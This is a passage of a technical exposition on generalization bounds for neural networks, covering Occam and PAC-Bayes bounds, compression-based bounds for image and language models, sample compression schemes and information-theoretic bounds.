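A classifier with no training errors gets a tighter bound. If its true error is $\varepsilon$, it fits all $m$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and the same calculation gives

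$$L_D(h)\le 1-\delta^{1/m}\,2^{-K(h)/m}.$$

The table applies both formulas to a classifier with zero training error, with $m=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Description | Bits | General bound | Bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short file | 16,000 | 33% | 20% |
| A classifier that fits random ten-class labels | about 166,000 | 107% | 90% |
| The small Inception network's weights, 32 bits each | 52.8 million | 1,913% | 100% |

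The middle row holds for almost every random labelling. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways, or about $2^{166{,}096}$, to assign one of ten labels to each of 50,000 images. Each description specifies one classifier, and therefore one labelling of the images. Fewer than $2^{166{,}076}$ descriptions are shorter than 166,076 bits, so these descriptions can fit fewer than one labelling in a million.

The bound for random labels is 90%, the same as the error of guessing among ten classes. In general, random labels from $c$ classes need about $m\log_2 c$ bits, and the formula for zero training error then gives $1-1/c$. The VC bound has to be at least this large for correct labels too, but the Occam bound can be smaller. If a network trained on correct labels fits them all and can be described in about 7,600 bits, or just under a kilobyte, its true error is at most 10%.

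Such a description may not exist. The last row of the table shows that storing the weights in the ordinary way gives a useless bound, so a good one requires a much shorter file. We must also fix the description language before seeing the data, just as we must fix the hypothesis class.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Describing every weight exactly wastes bits if the network would work as well with slightly different weights. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this waste by covering a *distribution* over classifiers. We choose a distribution $P$, called the prior, before seeing the data. After training we choose another distribution $Q$, and draw a fresh classifier from $Q$ for each prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

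$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\Big].$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The proof starts with one fixed classifier $h$ and its gap $g(h)$. Andreas Maurer showed that the average of $e^{2mg(h)^2}$ over the draw of the sample is at most $2\sqrt m$ when $m\ge8$. Since $P$ doesn't depend on the sample, the same bound holds after averaging over $P$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the average of $e^{2mg(h)^2}$ under $P$ is at most $2\sqrt m/\delta$.

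The step from $P$ to $Q$ uses an inequality that holds for every function $f$ and every $Q$:

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

Setting $f=2mg^2$ bounds the average squared gap under $Q$, which is at least the square of the average gap. Taking the square root gives the theorem. We can choose $Q$ after seeing the data because the inequality holds for every $Q$ at once.

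If $Q$ always returns the same classifier $h$, and $P(h)=2^{-K}$, the KL divergence is $K\ln2$. The Occam bound is therefore a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound, apart from a slightly larger confidence term. Wilson uses this to counter the common belief that PAC-Bayes bounds apply only to randomised classifiers.

Suppose the prior spreads each weight evenly between −1 and 1. If the network works equally well with a certain weight anywhere in an interval of length 1/8, that weight adds $\ln16\approx2.8$ nats, or 4 bits, to the KL divergence. A weight that makes no difference can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing. With 50,000 examples, the bound is non-vacuous only if the KL divergence is below 100,000 nats. For Inception's 1.6 million weights, that allows an average of 0.09 bits per weight, which is possible only if most of them hardly affect how well the network works.

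### Bounds below 100% for trained networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy calculated the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution and adjusted its mean and variance to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights.

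Dziugaite and Roy computed a bound of 16.1% on the error of a network with 472,000 weights. The bound applies to a version of the network with randomly drawn weights, which had a test error of 3.4%. It doesn't cover the original network, which had a test error of 1.8%. The KL divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 0.016 bits per weight. The square-root formula would give a bound of 24%, but they used a sharper version of the theorem, which replaces the squared gap between the two error rates with a KL divergence between them. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, the bound rose to 135%.

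*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) builds the prior from a compression method. A file format that gives some networks short codes in effect assigns them a high prior probability. For a compressed version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, the bound on the error was 96.5%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%, so the bound is barely informative.

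Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the file much shorter by training only a short list of numbers. They multiplied the list by a fixed random matrix and added the result to the initial weights. Anyone can regenerate the matrix and the initial weights from a random seed, so the file needs to contain only the list, with each number rounded to one of a few possible values. For example, a list of 1,000 numbers at 4 bits each gives an error bound 17 percentage points above the training error at 50,000 examples. A longer list fits the data better but makes the file longer.

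Their bounds depend strongly on where the prior came from:

| Source of the prior | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without any data | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| Network trained earlier on ImageNet | 35.1% | not applicable |
| Network trained on part of the training set | 16.6% | 40.9% |

All of these are upper bounds on the classification error of the compressed network. The bound in the last row uses only the examples that were not used to choose the prior. This is valid, but it makes the bound similar to an ordinary test. In the extreme case, we could train on half of CIFAR-10 and set $Q=P$. The KL divergence would then be zero, and the bound would be the error on the other 25,000 images plus 1.3 percentage points. Such a bound can be tight for any network that predicts well, whatever the reason.

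### Language models

In 2024 Lotfi et al. extended the method to GPT-2. They measured log-loss in bits per token and mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess to cap the loss. They trained the model inside a small random subspace of low-rank changes to its weights. The resulting bound was 12.12 bits, below the 15.62 bits of a uniform guess. For GPT-2 trained in the ordinary way, the bound was 70.76 bits, because its file is much longer.

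The tokens in a document depend on one another, so these bounds count each document as a single example. A follow-up paper in the same year counted tokens instead, which gives far more examples and makes the method usable for much larger models, including a compressed version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. But its bound covers only the expected loss on the next token after the contexts that occurred in the training data, not the loss on new documents.

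### Priors on functions and on weights

The KL divergence between two distributions over weights depends on how the network is parameterised. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. If the two groups of weights have the same norm, this more than doubles the sum of their squares, and so roughly doubles their contribution to the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior centred on zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether removing this ambiguity can tighten the bounds. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) addresses the related problem that the KL divergence tends to grow with the number of weights.

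Valle-Pérez and Louis avoid both problems by putting the prior on functions. Their $P$ is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function, so it adds up the probabilities of all weight settings that make identical predictions. If the functions that fit the sample have total prior probability $p$, the bound on the error is roughly $1-p^{1/m}$. With $m=10{,}000$ and $p=e^{-1000}$, that is about 10%. For two-class random labels, the probabilities of the $2^m$ labellings sum to 1, so $p$ for a typical labelling is at most about $2^{-m}$, and the bound is about 50% or more.

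They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. It was non-vacuous and correctly followed changes in the data, the architecture and the number of examples. But it covers a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, with probability proportional to the prior, so it gives the same value whichever optimiser trained the network. It also doesn't capture the effect of width.

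### Classifiers rebuilt from a few examples

The Occam bound also works if the description refers to the training data. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced *sample compression schemes*. In such a scheme, a compressor picks at most $k$ of the training examples and may add a few extra bits. A fixed reconstructor then builds a classifier from these alone, and the classifier must fit the whole sample.

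The smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples is a simple case. At most four examples determine it, one for each side. For any four positions in the sample, the rectangle they determine doesn't depend on the remaining examples, which therefore act as a test set. The union bound then has to cover only the possible choices of positions. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, give the resulting limit for a scheme with $b$ extra bits. The probability that the rebuilt classifier has a true error above $\varepsilon$ is less than

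$$2^b\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom mj(1-\varepsilon)^{m-j}.$$

For rectangles, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this limits the true error to 0.37%. The VC bound for zero training error gives 1.2%.

Sample compression can also handle memorised noise. In the earlier threshold example, the learner stored about 1,200 of its 10,000 training examples in a table of exceptions. We can rebuild this classifier from the exceptions, one more example that fixes the threshold and a few bits. This gives a bound of about 34% on its true error, which is 12%. For the classifier with the sides swapped and about 9,000 exceptions, the bound is 96% and the true error is 90%. The bound therefore distinguishes the two classifiers, which no uniform convergence bound can do.

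### Compression and the VC dimension

Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension $d$ has a compression scheme of bounded size. Some classes need at least $d$ examples, and Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a constant multiple of $d$ is always enough.

Moran and Yehudayoff proved that every class of finite VC dimension $d$ has a compression scheme of bounded size. They train many classifiers on small subsets of the sample. For any weighting of the training examples, at least one of these classifiers is right on at least two thirds of the total weight. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some mixture of the classifiers is therefore right with probability at least 2/3 on *every* example. A bounded number of classifiers can then be chosen from this mixture so that their majority vote fits the whole sample, and the scheme keeps the subsets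 on which they were trained. But the number of classifiers needed, and so the size of the scheme, can grow exponentially with $d$.

In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues at Google reduced the bound on the size of sample compression schemes to a polynomial in the VC dimension. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) proves that every class of VC dimension $d$ has a scheme that keeps on the order of $d^2\log^2d$ examples and $d\log^2d$ extra bits. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the proof without hints, for about $344. The system began with a scheme of order $d^{16}$, up to logarithmic factors, and improved it in several steps.

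Their scheme also takes a vote but specifies the voters more compactly. The compressor and the reconstructor agree in advance on an order for all the classifiers in the class. The compressor then keeps a set of inputs. For each labelling of these inputs that the class can produce, the first classifier in the order that produces it may vote. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, $n$ inputs give at most $(n+1)^d$ voters, and the reconstructor can identify them without knowing any labels. A further set of labelled examples, on the order of $d\log d$, determines the weight of each vote.

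The difficult part is choosing the inputs so that the voters include enough good classifiers. The proof adds inputs in rounds, and each round either achieves this or raises the entropy of a distribution over the groups of classifiers that the inputs separate. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds this entropy, so the process must stop.

The theorem answers a question about growth rates, but its constants are far too large to give useful error bounds. For straight lines in the plane, the proof allows tens of billions of stored examples. Three are enough in practice, because at most three examples determine the separating line with the widest margin.

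*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a compression scheme of size proportional to $d$ would show that the VC dimension governs how much of a sample one has to keep, as well as how many examples one needs for learning. Li (2026) announced a scheme of size $d$ in March, in *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions*, but eight months later Cai and colleagues, including Warmuth, still described the question as open. With infinitely many labels, learnability does not guarantee a compression scheme of bounded size, since Pabbaraju has constructed a learnable class that has none.

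### Information about the training sample

A classifier can also reveal which examples it was trained on, and the amount it reveals limits its gap. Take $m$ pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which one goes into the training sample, as in the proof of the VC inequality. Then look at which of the $2m$ examples the trained classifier gets wrong. The *evaluated conditional mutual information* is the amount this list of mistakes reveals about the coins. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, use the bound

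$$\mathbb E[L_D]\le2\,\mathbb E[L_S]+\frac{3I}{m},$$

where $I$ is this information in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 units).

The memorising table that answers +1 for every unseen input makes mistakes only on unseen examples labelled −1. In three quarters of the pairs, at least one member has that label, and the mistakes determine the coin. So $I$ is about $0.52m$, and the bound is 156%. The mistakes of a learner that rarely errs on unseen examples reveal much less, even if it stores its whole sample.

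The information that ERM on a class of VC dimension $d$ reveals about its $m$ training examples is at most of order $d\ln m$. Hanneke and Wang proved that a vote of five classifiers, each trained on a different fifth of the data, can reduce this to order $d$ in the realisable case. The resulting bound on the expected error has the best possible rate, but with their constants it drops below 100% only at roughly 29,000 examples per unit of VC dimension.

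### Why training finds short descriptions

The Occam bound doesn't explain why training should produce a classifier with a short description. Lotfi and colleagues say that compression alone is enough to explain many of the ways in which networks generalise. Their evidence is strongest on the difference between tasks. Their method produces short files for networks trained on structured data, but it can't do so for networks that fit random labels, because no short file exists for them.

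The evidence about ordinary training is weaker. Lotfi and colleagues trained their networks only within a small random subspace, which guaranteed that the networks were compressible. The results show that short, accurate classifiers exist for photographs and that gradient descent can find them inside such a subspace. Ordinary training adjusts every weight, and the resulting network may not have a comparably short description. For GPT-2, for example, the bound fell from 70.76 bits to 12.12 only after the researchers changed the training method.

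Wilson's evidence that networks favour functions with short descriptions comes from experiments by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, in which the preference was strongest in large transformers. Wilson also reports that recent bounds become tighter as models grow. If larger networks find shorter descriptions, the bounds would explain part of the benefit of size. But finding the length of a network's description still requires training the network and compressing it. A full explanation would predict that length from the task and the training method, and none of these bounds does that.
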